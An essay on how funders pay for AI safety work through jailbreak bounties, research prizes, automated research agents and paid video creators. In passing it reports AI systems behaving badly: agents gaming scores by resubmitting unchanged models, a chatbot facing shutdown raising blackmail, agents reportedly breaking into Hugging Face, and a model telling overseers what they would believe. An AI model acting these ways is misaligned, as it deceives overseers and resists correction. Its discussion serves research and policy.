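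A reported flaw is easier to check than a new benchmark. Several AI developers pay outside testers who find flaws, such as a way past a model's safeguards. Staff try to reproduce the flaw, and the developer pays according to its severity. The developer gets a specific problem to fix. But if few reports arrive, it can't tell whether the model is robust or few capable people looked.

Gray Swan, which runs public contests of this kind, offered $40,000 in prizes for one of them. It offered $500 to each of the 20 people who broke the models most often and $100 to each of the first 50 participants to score. It also set aside $3,000 for each model, to be split among everyone who broke it. Participants broke one model 1,723 times, so each success earned $1.74 from that pool. A shared pool limits what the funder spends, but testers can't know in advance what a flaw will earn. They also earn the same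 for a flaw that took a minute to find as for one that took a week, unless the organisers add something like Gray Swan's other prizes.

### Open conceptual questions

Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, includes many questions that nobody knows how to settle by experiment. The AI Alignment Prize, launched in November 2017, paid for written work on such questions. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the first round a success and tripled its planned prize money of $5,000. Participation fell in each later round.

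| Round | Entries | Winners | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (late 2017) | More than 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 (early 2018) | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 (mid-2018) | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 (late 2018) | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round. They thought it had stimulated good work but was not worth continuing in the same form. One former entrant suggested that newcomers had tried the first round and given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were. Another reader observed that every winner seemed either to work on alignment full time or to have financial support that left them free to enter. One winner replied that he had developed his idea in his spare time, alongside coursework and research on molecule design.

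Alexander Turner won $7,500, one of the two largest prizes in the last round, for a way to discourage AI systems from causing side effects. His method penalises a system for actions that change its ability to achieve other goals. Turner was still publishing alignment research in 2025, but he was working on the subject before he won, so the prize may have made little difference to his career.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Christiano, ran a larger contest on a narrower problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. This means training an AI system to report the information it has even when people can't check the answer. For example, a system might guard a diamond and predict what a security camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. The system's internal state might contain the information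 that the diamond is gone. But if people trained the system by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it might answer that the diamond is safe, because that's what someone watching the footage would believe.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited entrants to propose a training method, and staff looked for a hypothetical case in which it would fail. A method that fell short of a full solution still earned $5,000 if it could handle every counterexample published so far, so that staff would need a new one to break it. Staff could award up to $50,000 for a promising idea they hadn't considered. They also gave four people a total of $11,000 for proposals made before the contest, a small case of retroactive funding. Publishing the counterexamples gave entrants a fairly concrete target, although the Center warned that the rules weren't fully precise and that awards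 were at its discretion.

An early round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards, including $20,000 for Sam Marks. The Center received 197 proposals in total and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, but no $50,000 prize. Some entries contained arguments or counterexamples that were new to the staff, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The Center said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" and that its standards had shifted slightly during the contest.

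$274,000 looks expensive for the new ideas it bought, especially as the total leaves out the time staff spent reading 197 proposals. But the Center also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and it may have done better at that. Marks later joined Anthropic, and another winner, Jacob Hilton, later joined the Center, though Hilton already worked at OpenAI when he entered. A fair test would compare all the winners' later careers with those of similar people who never took part, but nobody seems to have done this.

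Later contests offered more money for work that was no easier to score, including first prizes of $50,000 in the AI Worldviews Contest run by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The largest recent prize fund is for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Martian, an interpretability company, offers $1 million for research on models that write code, with applications due by February 2026. It chose code because people can test a program by running it. Martian will use the money for grants for promising plans as well as awards for finished work.

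Martian wants explanations that hold beyond the examples researchers used to find them, help engineers, cover more than a fragment of a model's behaviour and remain practical for the largest models. Its judges will consider how far each piece of work could advance these goals, which leaves them a great deal of discretion. Martian complains that the field lacks shared benchmarks and often accepts explanations because they look right. It therefore invites entrants to build better benchmarks, which a more objective prize would need. Martian does not appear to have announced any winners.

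### Proposals for much larger prizes

The money from AI companies has prompted much larger proposals. A 2026 proposal calls for a prize of $100 million or more for a safety goal that is hard to reach but easy to recognise. It doesn't name the goal, and choosing one is the difficult part. It also includes rolling bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for items such as a working benchmark, a reproduction of a paper's central claim or a verified circuit (a set of a model's internal components that together perform some task).

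Some of these items are easier to check than others. A funder can rerun a reproduction, but people disagree about what counts as verifying a circuit. Martian gives the example of a well-known circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that helps identify which person a sentence refers to. The circuit explains the model's behaviour on sentences that follow a fixed template but not on realistic text. A funder offering a bounty for a verified circuit would have to specify how far beyond the original examples the explanation must hold.

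Another proposal is to spend a few million dollars on choosing and defining outcomes before announcing any prizes. Researchers would estimate what each outcome is worth, and lawyers and economists would work out whether a contract could specify it. This seems sensible for a fund with billions of dollars. The ELK contest shows that assessing entries can still require a lot of judgement even after researchers have described a problem in detail.

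Some supporters of prizes would start with compute verification, which means checking what AI hardware is used for. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has argued for retrofitting data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Countries that agreed to stop training more powerful models could then keep using the ones they had. A funder could make an advance market commitment to buy a set number of the retrofitting devices, or offer a prize for a working prototype that meets cost and quality requirements. Prizes could also cover hardware security and cryptographic proofs of what a computer has run.

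The argument for starting there is that engineers can describe the product in detail and be fairly confident it would be useful. Nobody could specify a solution to alignment in that detail without settling questions that researchers still dispute. A funder could instead promise a huge sum, perhaps billions, to be paid when a varied panel of experts agrees that alignment is solved, but that would do little for the many smaller advances needed on the way. Annual prizes for the best papers could reward those advances, but they would take up the time of the same experts whom funders already struggle to find.

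AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from systems trying to cause it, falls somewhere in between. A contest could ask entrants to use a weak model as a monitor to catch harmful actions by a stronger one, with a minimum success rate and a limit on computing power. This idea is inspired by ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems that solve abstract puzzles (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center). Nobody won its grand prize in 2025, but it also gave awards for papers. The top paper award went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for a tiny model that scored only about 8% on the harder set of puzzles. A control contest could similarly set aside some money for ideas that don't yet produce the best score.

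In interpretability, puzzles with planted secrets work well, but a prize tied to one technique could soon be out of date. Many researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Martian recounts that Google DeepMind gave the approach lower priority after a simpler method did better on a safety task.

It seems right that the requirements for a hardware prize can be specified, but checking whether a device meets them is harder than the argument for these prizes assumes. A device that blocks training has to work even when its owner is determined to get round it, and a fixed list of tests can't show that it does. The funder would have to pay skilled people to attack each prototype. There is also no established market for these devices. The pneumococcal commitment raised the price of a vaccine that countries wanted to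 distribute, whereas the owner of a data centre has little reason to limit what it can do unless a government insists. Until one does, a prize for a prototype looks more useful than a promise to buy thousands of devices. A tested prototype might also make it easier for governments to reach an agreement.

Supporters also see advantages for donors in paying later. If donors' investments grow quickly, a prize paid in several years will cost them a smaller share of their wealth than a grant today, and by then AI systems might help judge the entries. Independent judges could also reassure researchers who would rather not take money directly from AI company employees. But a prize that pays years later is poorly suited to work that researchers need before the next generation of models.

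### What changes when AI systems do the research?

The previous section's case for prizes depends on the assumption that people know more about their own abilities than a funder does. That is less true when much of the work consists of running AI agents available to anyone. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on the kind of problem a bounty might cover in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The study came out of an Anthropic fellowship programme, and the company first published it in August 2026 under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is more accurate because the main experiments covered only failures that existing benchmarks can measure.

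The ten failures included deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score. It could see the other agents' results before trying again. The agents never saw the test questions, and Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure secret. On all ten secret benchmarks, models trained with the agents' top-scoring method did better than the untrained model.

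Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety $150 an hour, for up to eight hours, to propose methods. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

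In another experiment, more relevant to bounties, they started 30 new searches from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. On these problems, at least, a funder would have gained little by attracting a researcher with a good initial idea.

Using agents is also much cheaper. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, so running five for the full 48 hours costs $960, less than the cost of eight hours of one researcher's time. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 hours of processor time, which adds $150 to $300 at $2 to $4 an hour, and testing them adds some more. A funder that offered $50,000 for the best improvement on such a benchmark would mostly be paying for computing, at many times its actual cost. The funder could run the search itself, since Anthropic has released the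 software.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents also outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Both studies come from the company that sells the Claude models, so independent replications would be valuable. Even so, a funder should probably try an automated search before announcing a bounty for a higher score on an existing benchmark.

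Defenders of prizes reply that agents do best when every attempt earns a score that shows whether they are getting closer, whereas prizes are meant for clear goals with no known method. The Jane Street puzzle is that kind of problem, because entrants learn little about the right trigger from a wrong guess. Entrants used language models heavily, and one pair set up an automated assistant to try prompts on the three models, yet two of the three were never fully solved. This modestly supports the defenders' reply. But access to the models was slow, and the contest took place in early 2026, so newer agents with more computing power might do better.

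The distinction can also disappear as researchers learn to measure partial progress. Chen and colleagues propose software that would take a few examples of a newly discovered failure and automatically build a test for it. Agents could then start improving their scores on the test, so the period in which a goal is clear but agents have nothing to optimise might be short.

If so, bounties would be most useful for finding failures that nobody has measured yet. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. They warn that some failures lack benchmarks because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth testing. A funder could pay for a convincing demonstration of such a failure or a benchmark that detects it. SafeBench paid for benchmarks, and its judges had to assess their usefulness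 themselves. Automation may therefore shift bounty money towards results that are harder to check.

Computing power could also become a larger part of what funders provide. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, held in 2024 to study cooperation between language models, contestants received $33,000 in computing support. Such support lets people with good ideas and little money enter. It would help them less in a contest won by whoever runs the longest search.

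Automated entrants also make careful checking more important. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning, which a bounty organiser may never see. An organiser can limit the number of submissions and base the payment on a final test that nobody has used before. Neither precaution helps much with a problem like ELK, which Chen and colleagues count among the tasks that remain hard to supervise.

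## Should funders pay communicators for reaching an audience?

Communication is the part of AI safety in which a funder could most easily promise to pay for results. Anyone can look up a video's view count in seconds, the figure comes from the platform rather than the person asking for money, and much of the audience watches within days. A funder could offer $400 for every video about AI risk that reaches 100,000 views, and would have to judge only whether each video was accurate and on topic. By contrast, a research contest can take up weeks of experts' time, because somebody has to read and judge the entries.

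### What does an audience count measure?

A view means that a video played on somebody's screen, perhaps for only a few seconds. Watch time is the total time people spent watching, but usually only the creator can see it, so a funder has to ask for screenshots. Follower and subscriber counts are public and suggest that people want to see more, but follows and subscriptions are much rarer than views. Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker who posts short clips of interviews about AI, gave figures for his most viewed TikTok in a discussion of Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a comparison of AI safety video channels. The clip had 1.4 million views. About 18% of viewers were still watching halfway through, and 11,000 people, fewer than 1%, became followers.

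Platforms don't record whether anyone changed their mind, so a funder who wants to know has to survey people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works mainly through newspapers and magazines, did this for some of its own articles and videos. Its founder wrote in the same discussion that on average 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI threatens human survival, and that the change lasted. The founder also estimated that the organisation had persuaded about 1.8 million people. That figure is much less certain, because it relies mostly on newspaper circulation, and someone who reads an article for a survey probably pays more attention than someone leafing through a paper.

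Viewers' actions are easier to count when the creator asks for something specific. In May 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations showed viewers how to email their political representatives about AI in 17 seconds, using a tool from ControlAI, a British nonprofit. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* credits the video with more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5%. Trazzi, who had talked to people at ControlAI, said this was many more emails than the organisation got from a video with Rational Animations, a much larger channel. He thought this was because Siliconversations had devoted the whole video to the request.

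The simplest audience milestones, which count views or followers, can conflict with what the funder ultimately wants. Trazzi left requests out of his TikToks because viewers who hear one tend to leave instead of rewatching the clip, and the platform then shows it to fewer people. A creator paid by the view would have a financial reason to do the same, even if the funder cared most about the emails.

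### How much attention does a dollar buy?

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes estimates of how much good global health charities do with each dollar. Marcus Abramovitch, who doubted that AI safety was so short of grantmakers, wanted something similar for AI safety. He and Austin Chen of Manifund started with YouTube because its figures are easy to get. Abramovitch and Chen ranked about ten channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar, where

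quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

The first three terms give total watch time. Abramovitch collected views and video lengths from YouTube with a short program, and assumed that people watched 33% of each video unless the creator sent him real figures. The other terms are his own judgements:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person anywhere in the world counts as 1, and most values should fall between 1 and 10. Abramovitch suggested that a video seen only by the US president might score a billion.
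- Qf is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with an average minute from Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber.
- Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite.

Suppose a ten-minute video costs $10,000 and gets 100,000 views. If people watch a third of it on average, the video yields about 33 viewer-minutes per dollar. With an audience factor of 4, a fidelity of 0.5 and a perfectly matched message, the score doubles to 67. Somebody who gave the same audience a factor of 12 would get 200.

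Abramovitch counted unpaid time as a cost, valued at the salary each creator could have earned elsewhere, so that working for free wouldn't make a channel look efficient. He subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from each channel's costs. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A dollar of YouTube advertising would buy about eight unadjusted minutes, and a dollar spent on a Super Bowl commercial would buy about 24 after an adjustment for its American audience. Neither figure includes the cost of making the advertisement. Two channels that earn money, AI Species and The Cognitive Revolution, did best, along with well-produced videos of five to 30 minutes. AI in Context, run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, also did well, although it had spent about $126,000 on one video. Rational Animations had spent $4.4 million and came eighth.

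Several creators disputed their figures. Miles said the study understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15, because it overestimated his funding and left out his videos for another channel, Computerphile. Chen replied that the cost was meant to include income Miles had given up. The estimate of Trazzi's TikTok watch time was about nine times too low. On the day he planned to publish, Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for the figure, received view counts instead, and estimated the watch time.

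The quality factors are even less certain. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall quality of 0.2, while Trazzi gave it 2.7. Miles's audience got a high rating partly because Abramovitch had asked about 50 people to name AI safety creators and everyone mentioned Miles first. Abramovitch had met nearly all of these people at a San Francisco workspace or a local social event. Three people told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Funders would want to know about such outcomes, but nobody has counted them for the other channels.

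The ranking also depends on treating every minute as equally valuable. When a commenter ranked the same channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok came first with 217, and AI in Context came second with 36. Critics of the original ranking argued that the first minute somebody hears about AI risk matters far more than the hundredth. Abramovitch doubted that people ever act on a one-minute video. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, agreed with him and cited advertising prices, estimating that a short-form view earns a creator 10 to 100 times less than a long-form one. Advertisers have good reason to measure influence carefully, but they care about sales, and introducing people to a new idea may work differently.

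A director of interactive training films raised a more basic objection, that the study measures cost per view rather than effectiveness. He has an interest in saying so, since his own films test what people learn, but he is right that YouTube doesn't show whether viewers understood or believed a video. Another commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bednets a charity hands out, as opposed to the malaria cases it prevents. Bednet counts are more informative than viewer-minutes, because researchers have run trials on how many cases bednets prevent, and nobody has a similar figure for how many viewer-minutes it takes to change a career or a vote.

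Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted career changes, protests and letters to governments, and he didn't think his ranking should cause large shifts in funding. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* proposes multiplying a video's views by the share of viewers who take a requested action. It concedes that this would undervalue a video that starts someone on a career change lasting years.

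Organizations are already using figures like these to raise money. Mox, the San Francisco workspace, advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 creators by claiming that a dollar spent on AI safety video buys "approximately 120 viewer minutes". That may be a fair average for established channels, but it is weak evidence about new creators, many of whom will never find an audience.

### What did Michaël Trazzi's grant buy?

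In August 2025 Trazzi asked donors on Manifund for $40,000 to post clips about AI on TikTok and YouTube for 20 weeks. He aimed for 6.5 million to 10 million views and at least 15,000 followers. In his best case, each week would cost $2,000 and bring in 500,000 views, or $4 per 1,000 views, compared with the $5 to $15 he estimated for TikTok advertising. He later cut the goal to $29,700 because he expected to continue the work with money from elsewhere.

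Donors were paying for his time, whether or not he met the targets. He promised to work fewer weeks if he raised less, and he would have kept the money for the weeks he worked even if nobody had watched.

Trazzi reported 2.6 million views in the first two weeks and 2.4 million in the next two. That was two and a half times his best-case rate, at a cost of about $1.60 per 1,000 views. His TikTok following grew from 2,000 to 18,000, passing the 15,000 target with 16 weeks to go. If donors had promised a bonus for reaching that target, they would have had to pay it within a month, and the bonus would have given him no reason to continue. His updates cover only those four weeks, and he doesn't appear to have posted a final report on the grant.

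Chance played a large part in these numbers. A single clip of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, got 1.2 million of the first 2.6 million views. The subject mattered too. Before the grant, one of Trazzi's most popular clips, with 600,000 views, showed Sam Altman of OpenAI talking about the privacy of ChatGPT conversations in a lawsuit. A clip about AI systems automating AI research got 55,000. One donor pointed out that some of the most watched clips barely touched on AI safety. Trazzi answered that popular clips draw people in, and that TikTok then shows them his more serious ones. This is plausible, but view counts can't confirm it.

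Donors also argued about the price. Abramovitch thought $100,000 a year was too much for reposting short clips, and believed students or people in cheaper countries could get four or five times as much impact for the money. Trazzi replied that he spent five or six hours a day searching podcasts and another two or three editing, and that a newcomer might spend months building an audience and fail. Spartz agreed that the work took rare skill. Paying a set price per view would have made this argument unnecessary, since anyone who could do the job for less could have proved it by taking the offer.

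Such a price would miss a video's influence on particular viewers, which may have been the main effect of another of Trazzi's projects. He spent $13,500 on contractors for a video about a hunger strike at Google DeepMind, which got 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watch time. That is $155 per 1,000 views, almost 100 times the cost of his TikTok views, and only about 12 minutes of watch time per dollar. A couple of weeks later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would pause AI development if everyone else did too. Trazzi considers this the video's main impact, because friends at DeepMind had sent him comments and he assumes their colleagues also watched it. This is weak evidence that the video caused the remark. But if it did, a few viewers at DeepMind mattered more than millions elsewhere, and a milestone based on views would have paid Trazzi almost nothing for reaching them.

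### How do creator programmes pay?

The largest experiment so far was Plz Don't Kill Us, which brought nearly 60 creators to Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley, for July 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most established organisations concerned with AI and human extinction, partly funded it. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* (2026), the creators lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, on any subject. Anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave.

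Fellows kept their free lodging as long as they kept posting, no matter how few people watched. This let them try something unpopular without losing their place in the house.

Most of the programme's fellows had no viral video, and the most viewed video on its feed had nothing to do with AI. It showed a young woman admitting to her best friend that she had texted her ex-boyfriend. The best-known AI video, by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, corrected misinformation about how much water data centres use and got more than 6 million views. It may have improved public understanding of AI, but it didn't warn people about AI's dangers.

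The organisers had told fellows that they didn't need to post about AI. They hoped to find talented people, help them build audiences and call on them later. One fellow with 1.3 million followers, who had mostly posted about hair and fashion, later made a video about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which is similar to how the organisers described success. The first month's views would be a poor measure of this strategy.

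However, one organiser, keltan (who writes his name in lower case), also hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. That looks difficult, because a video essayist who mentored the fellows described the event as a "multi-million-dollar thing". If it cost even $1 million, the videos would need 67 million to 200 million views to match TikTok advertising at Trazzi's prices, and many of those views would have nothing to do with AI.

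The Frame Fellowship, which ran for eight weeks in early 2026 with about a dozen creators, used a quota to control subject matter. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that 60% of what they posted had to concern AI's effects on society, such as lost jobs or the risk of catastrophe. A quota is easy to check and keeps funded work on the subject without rewarding whichever topic gets the most views, but it doesn't ensure that anybody watches.

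The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, uses audience size mainly to choose whom to fund. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* invites applications from creators who already have a following, and its examples include explainer series, newsletters and a TikTok account with daily AI news. The institute had backed 30 projects by spring 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The grants fund projects, but an applicant's past audience gives the funder better evidence than a plan alone.

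ControlAI pays established creators for particular videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored on SciShow, the author Hank Green's science channel, got 1.8 million. The comparison shows how much an existing audience helps, but not whether the sponsorships were good value, because the view counts are reported without ControlAI's costs.

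### Has any funder published a price per view?

No AI safety funder appears to have published an offer that pays creators purely for reaching audience milestones. The closest thing is a proposal from somebody looking for a funder. Singh (2025), in *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program*, asked Manifund donors for up to $55,000 to pay more than 100 creators with 10,000 to 100,000 followers each. His team would turn research papers into short briefs, check the finished videos for accuracy and pay according to views seven days after publication:

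| Views after seven days | Payment | Cost per 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5,000 | Nothing | $0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | $100 | $20, falling to $2 |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | $200 | $4, falling to $2 |
| Over 100,000 | $400 | $4, falling as views rise |

Singh's proposal had raised nothing six days before its December 2025 deadline. Donors may have rejected the idea, doubted the team or missed the page. Singh said ten creators had already joined and reached more than a million views. In January 2026 he began leading the Frame Fellowship, which supports creators while they work.

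His prices show how carefully a funder would have to write such an offer. At the advertising rates Trazzi quotes, 5,000 TikTok views cost $25 to $75, so a creator could buy enough views to earn $100 and keep the difference. The payment steps are also a problem, because someone with 99,000 views on the sixth day could double the payment by getting another 1,000 views. A flat rate per view would remove the steps, but it would still pay for bought views unless the funder excluded them.

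Companies that pay people to cut clips from longer videos have dealt with some of these problems. WayinVideo offered $1.50 per 1,000 views, up to $350 per clip, for clips of a financial talk show. It banned bought views and could reclaim the money if a clip was taken down within 30 days of the campaign's end. MrBeast, the most popular creator on YouTube, paid editors $50 per 100,000 views, or 50 cents per 1,000, according to Bloomberg's *Paid Armies of 'Clippers' Boost Internet Stars Like MrBeast* (2025). That is less than a third of the cost per view of Trazzi's first four weeks, though clips of a famous entertainer are presumably easier to spread than clips of AI researchers.

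These commercial offers work because the buyer already has the content and wants people to see it. An AI safety funder could do the same with an interview or documentary it considers accurate and important, and pay anyone who spreads approved clips. It could also pay for actions it can count, for example a small sum for each email sent through ControlAI's tool, as long as it checks that the senders are real. Paying per view is much less suitable for original work, because the funder wants creators to choose good subjects and explain them well, and an audience count reveals little about either.

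### Does paying for attention damage trust?

At Frame's closing event, Spartz described how he won an audience for his video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to prevent it. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it went on to get 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. He had taken the word from a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper. But the view count doesn't show how many viewers understood that they were hearing about an experiment, because it would also include anyone who took the title for news.

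YouTube already pays creators for views through advertising, and Spartz knew which title would do better without a donor telling him. A milestone payment would add to the pressure to attract views, whereas an ordinary grant gives creators some room to resist it. Frightening people may also be a poor way to get them to act. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that advises creators, notes in Manifund's *Scaling AI safety awareness via content creators* that fear can make people defensive or passive unless they also hear about something they can do.

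Defenders of the sponsorships point out that careful explanations have reached few people. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, describes a "massive awareness gap with the public". The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that people rank extinction last among their worries about AI. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. If they are right, a sponsored video that makes such a claim misinforms its viewers and does more harm as its audience grows.

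Critics also accuse donors of manufacturing grassroots support. In late 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed that donors had created the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces more than $1 billion for work on AI's existential risks to a small circle of donors. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar charge when Plz Don't Kill Us opened for applications, blaming "unaccountable dark money".

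Payments to creators can't explain much of the distrust Sacks was describing. He made his claim before Frame or Plz Don't Kill Us began, and for most of the previous decade the same donors had focused on persuading elite institutions. Weiss-Blatt's total includes money for studying the risks as well as for campaigning. The charge is stronger against the newer programmes, which aim to build a public following for a cause that a few donors chose.

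Some fellows hardly dispute the accusation. When Transformer asked about it, a fellow called Camden replied, "That does fit the technical definition. Like, sure." Another, Wyn, said that artists have always needed money, and that audiences still decide whom they like. The organisers' main defence is that they left fellows free to disagree. Ronny Fernandez, who ran the programme with the writer Aella, said he would encourage a fellow who wanted to make a video against taking extinction risk seriously. The reporter watched hundreds of the programme's videos and saw none that made that argument.

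That can happen without anyone giving orders. The organisers picked the fellows, housed them for a month and introduced them to prominent people who believe AI could kill everyone. Fernandez himself worried that fellows would want to agree with organisers they admired. A funder that wants to show it isn't buying opinions could pay known sceptics too, and publish the terms so that outsiders can check them.

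Viewers also need to know who paid. Green's viewers could learn that ControlAI had sponsored the SciShow episode, but a critic writing on fromjason.xyz objected that Green ended the video by recommending ControlAI, which had financed it. The critic distinguished this from sponsoring a video that the creator would have made anyway. When asked about the sponsorship, Green pointed to unsponsored interviews on his own channel, including some with critics of AI company hype. He said he takes all these views seriously but leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone. ControlAI therefore probably did not buy his opinion, but it did pay to present its views to a large audience.

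The other side of the debate uses the same methods. AI Directory, relaying a WIRED investigation, describes a campaign by a political fundraising group linked to AI executives. In one video, a lifestyle influencer stood in front of an American flag and told her followers that the country should invest in "American-made AI". Viewers often mistake such videos for personal recommendations. Creators can also make the offers public. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder discussed paid offers in a YouTube video in September 2026.

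Milestone payments make disclosure harder because creators publish before they know whether they will be paid. Much of a video's audience watches in the first few days, so a creator who waits for the payment before disclosing it will be too late for most viewers. The funder should therefore require every video that could qualify to disclose the offer when it is published.

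## How do payment targets distort the work, and what limits the damage?

A view count is a fair guide to a video's popularity as long as nobody gets paid for it. Once a funder pays for views, creators have a reason to raise the count in ways that don't improve the video, such as sensational titles. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The law applies to every outcome payment, so it doesn't help a funder decide how much to pay for a target or when to avoid one. An economic theory from 1991 is more useful for those decisions.

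### Strong pay for one task among several

Most jobs include some work that is easy to measure and some that isn't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing because the tests don't cover these. The paper shows that the opponents can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

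The reason is that pay also directs attention. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

bonus per hour of measured work = B₁ − d × B₂.

The best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is what that hour is worth to the funder, minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose a funder values another hour spent on reach at $50 and another hour of fact-checking at $60, and each extra hour on reach displaces half an hour of fact-checking. The best bonus is $50 − 0.5 × $60, or $20 an hour. If the worker dislikes risk and the measure is noisy, the best bonus is closer to zero. If extra work on reach instead leads to more fact-checking, the funder should pay more than $50.

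Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if he neglects those entirely. Any bonus for speed would lead him to put all his effort into speed. With a fixed wage he gains nothing by favouring speed or quality, so he is willing to divide his time as the owner asks. This result depends on people doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, because they enjoy it or take pride in it.

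Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend splitting jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks for strong incentive pay and someone else does the rest for a steadier wage. A funder could pay editors for each view their clips get and pay a fact-checker a salary to approve the clips.

### A creator with 40 hours a month

Suppose a creator has 40 hours a month to split between expanding her reach and checking her facts. Each hour spent on reach, such as editing and promotion, brings 10,000 views. Her videos need ten hours of checking a month to be accurate, and checking brings no views. A funder pays her $5 per 1,000 views.

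She therefore earns $50 for each hour she spends on reach and nothing for checking. If she cares only about money, she spends all 40 hours on reach, gets 400,000 views and earns $2,000. Checking properly would cut her views to 300,000 and her pay to $1,500.

A flat stipend of $2,000 removes this $500 penalty for being accurate. If she takes some pride in her work, she will probably do the checking when the funder asks for it. But the stipend doesn't reward checking either, so if she cares only about money, she has no reason to do more than the minimum needed to keep it.

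The funder could instead keep the price per view but pay nothing for any month in which a reviewer finds a serious error. The creator then earns $1,500 if she checks her work and nothing if she doesn't, so she spends ten hours on accuracy. However, somebody has to review everything. If that takes five hours a month at $100 an hour, it costs $500, a third of what the creator earns.

A random audit is cheaper. Suppose the funder reviews 30% of months, chosen after she has published, and withholds the month's pay if it finds an error. If she skips the checks, she now earns $2,000 in only 70% of months, an average of $1,400, so she does better by checking. The audits cost an average of $150 a month. Any audit rate above 25% would make checking the better choice for her.

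| Arrangement | Hours on accuracy if she cares only about money | Views | Her pay | Average cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 per 1,000 views | 0 | 400,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Flat stipend | No financial reason to spend any | Depends on her | $2,000 | $0 |
| $5 per 1,000 views, every month reviewed | 10 | 300,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $5 per 1,000 views, 30% of months audited | 10 | 300,000 | $1,500 | $150 |

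These figures assume that if she skips the checks in a month, a reviewer who looks at that month will always find an error. If the reviewer would find one in only half of such months, the funder has to review more than half of all months. If the reviewer would find one in fewer than a quarter of them, reviewing every month isn't enough unless the penalty is larger than a month's pay. Reviewers are also better at spotting false statements than at spotting videos that mislead without saying anything false.

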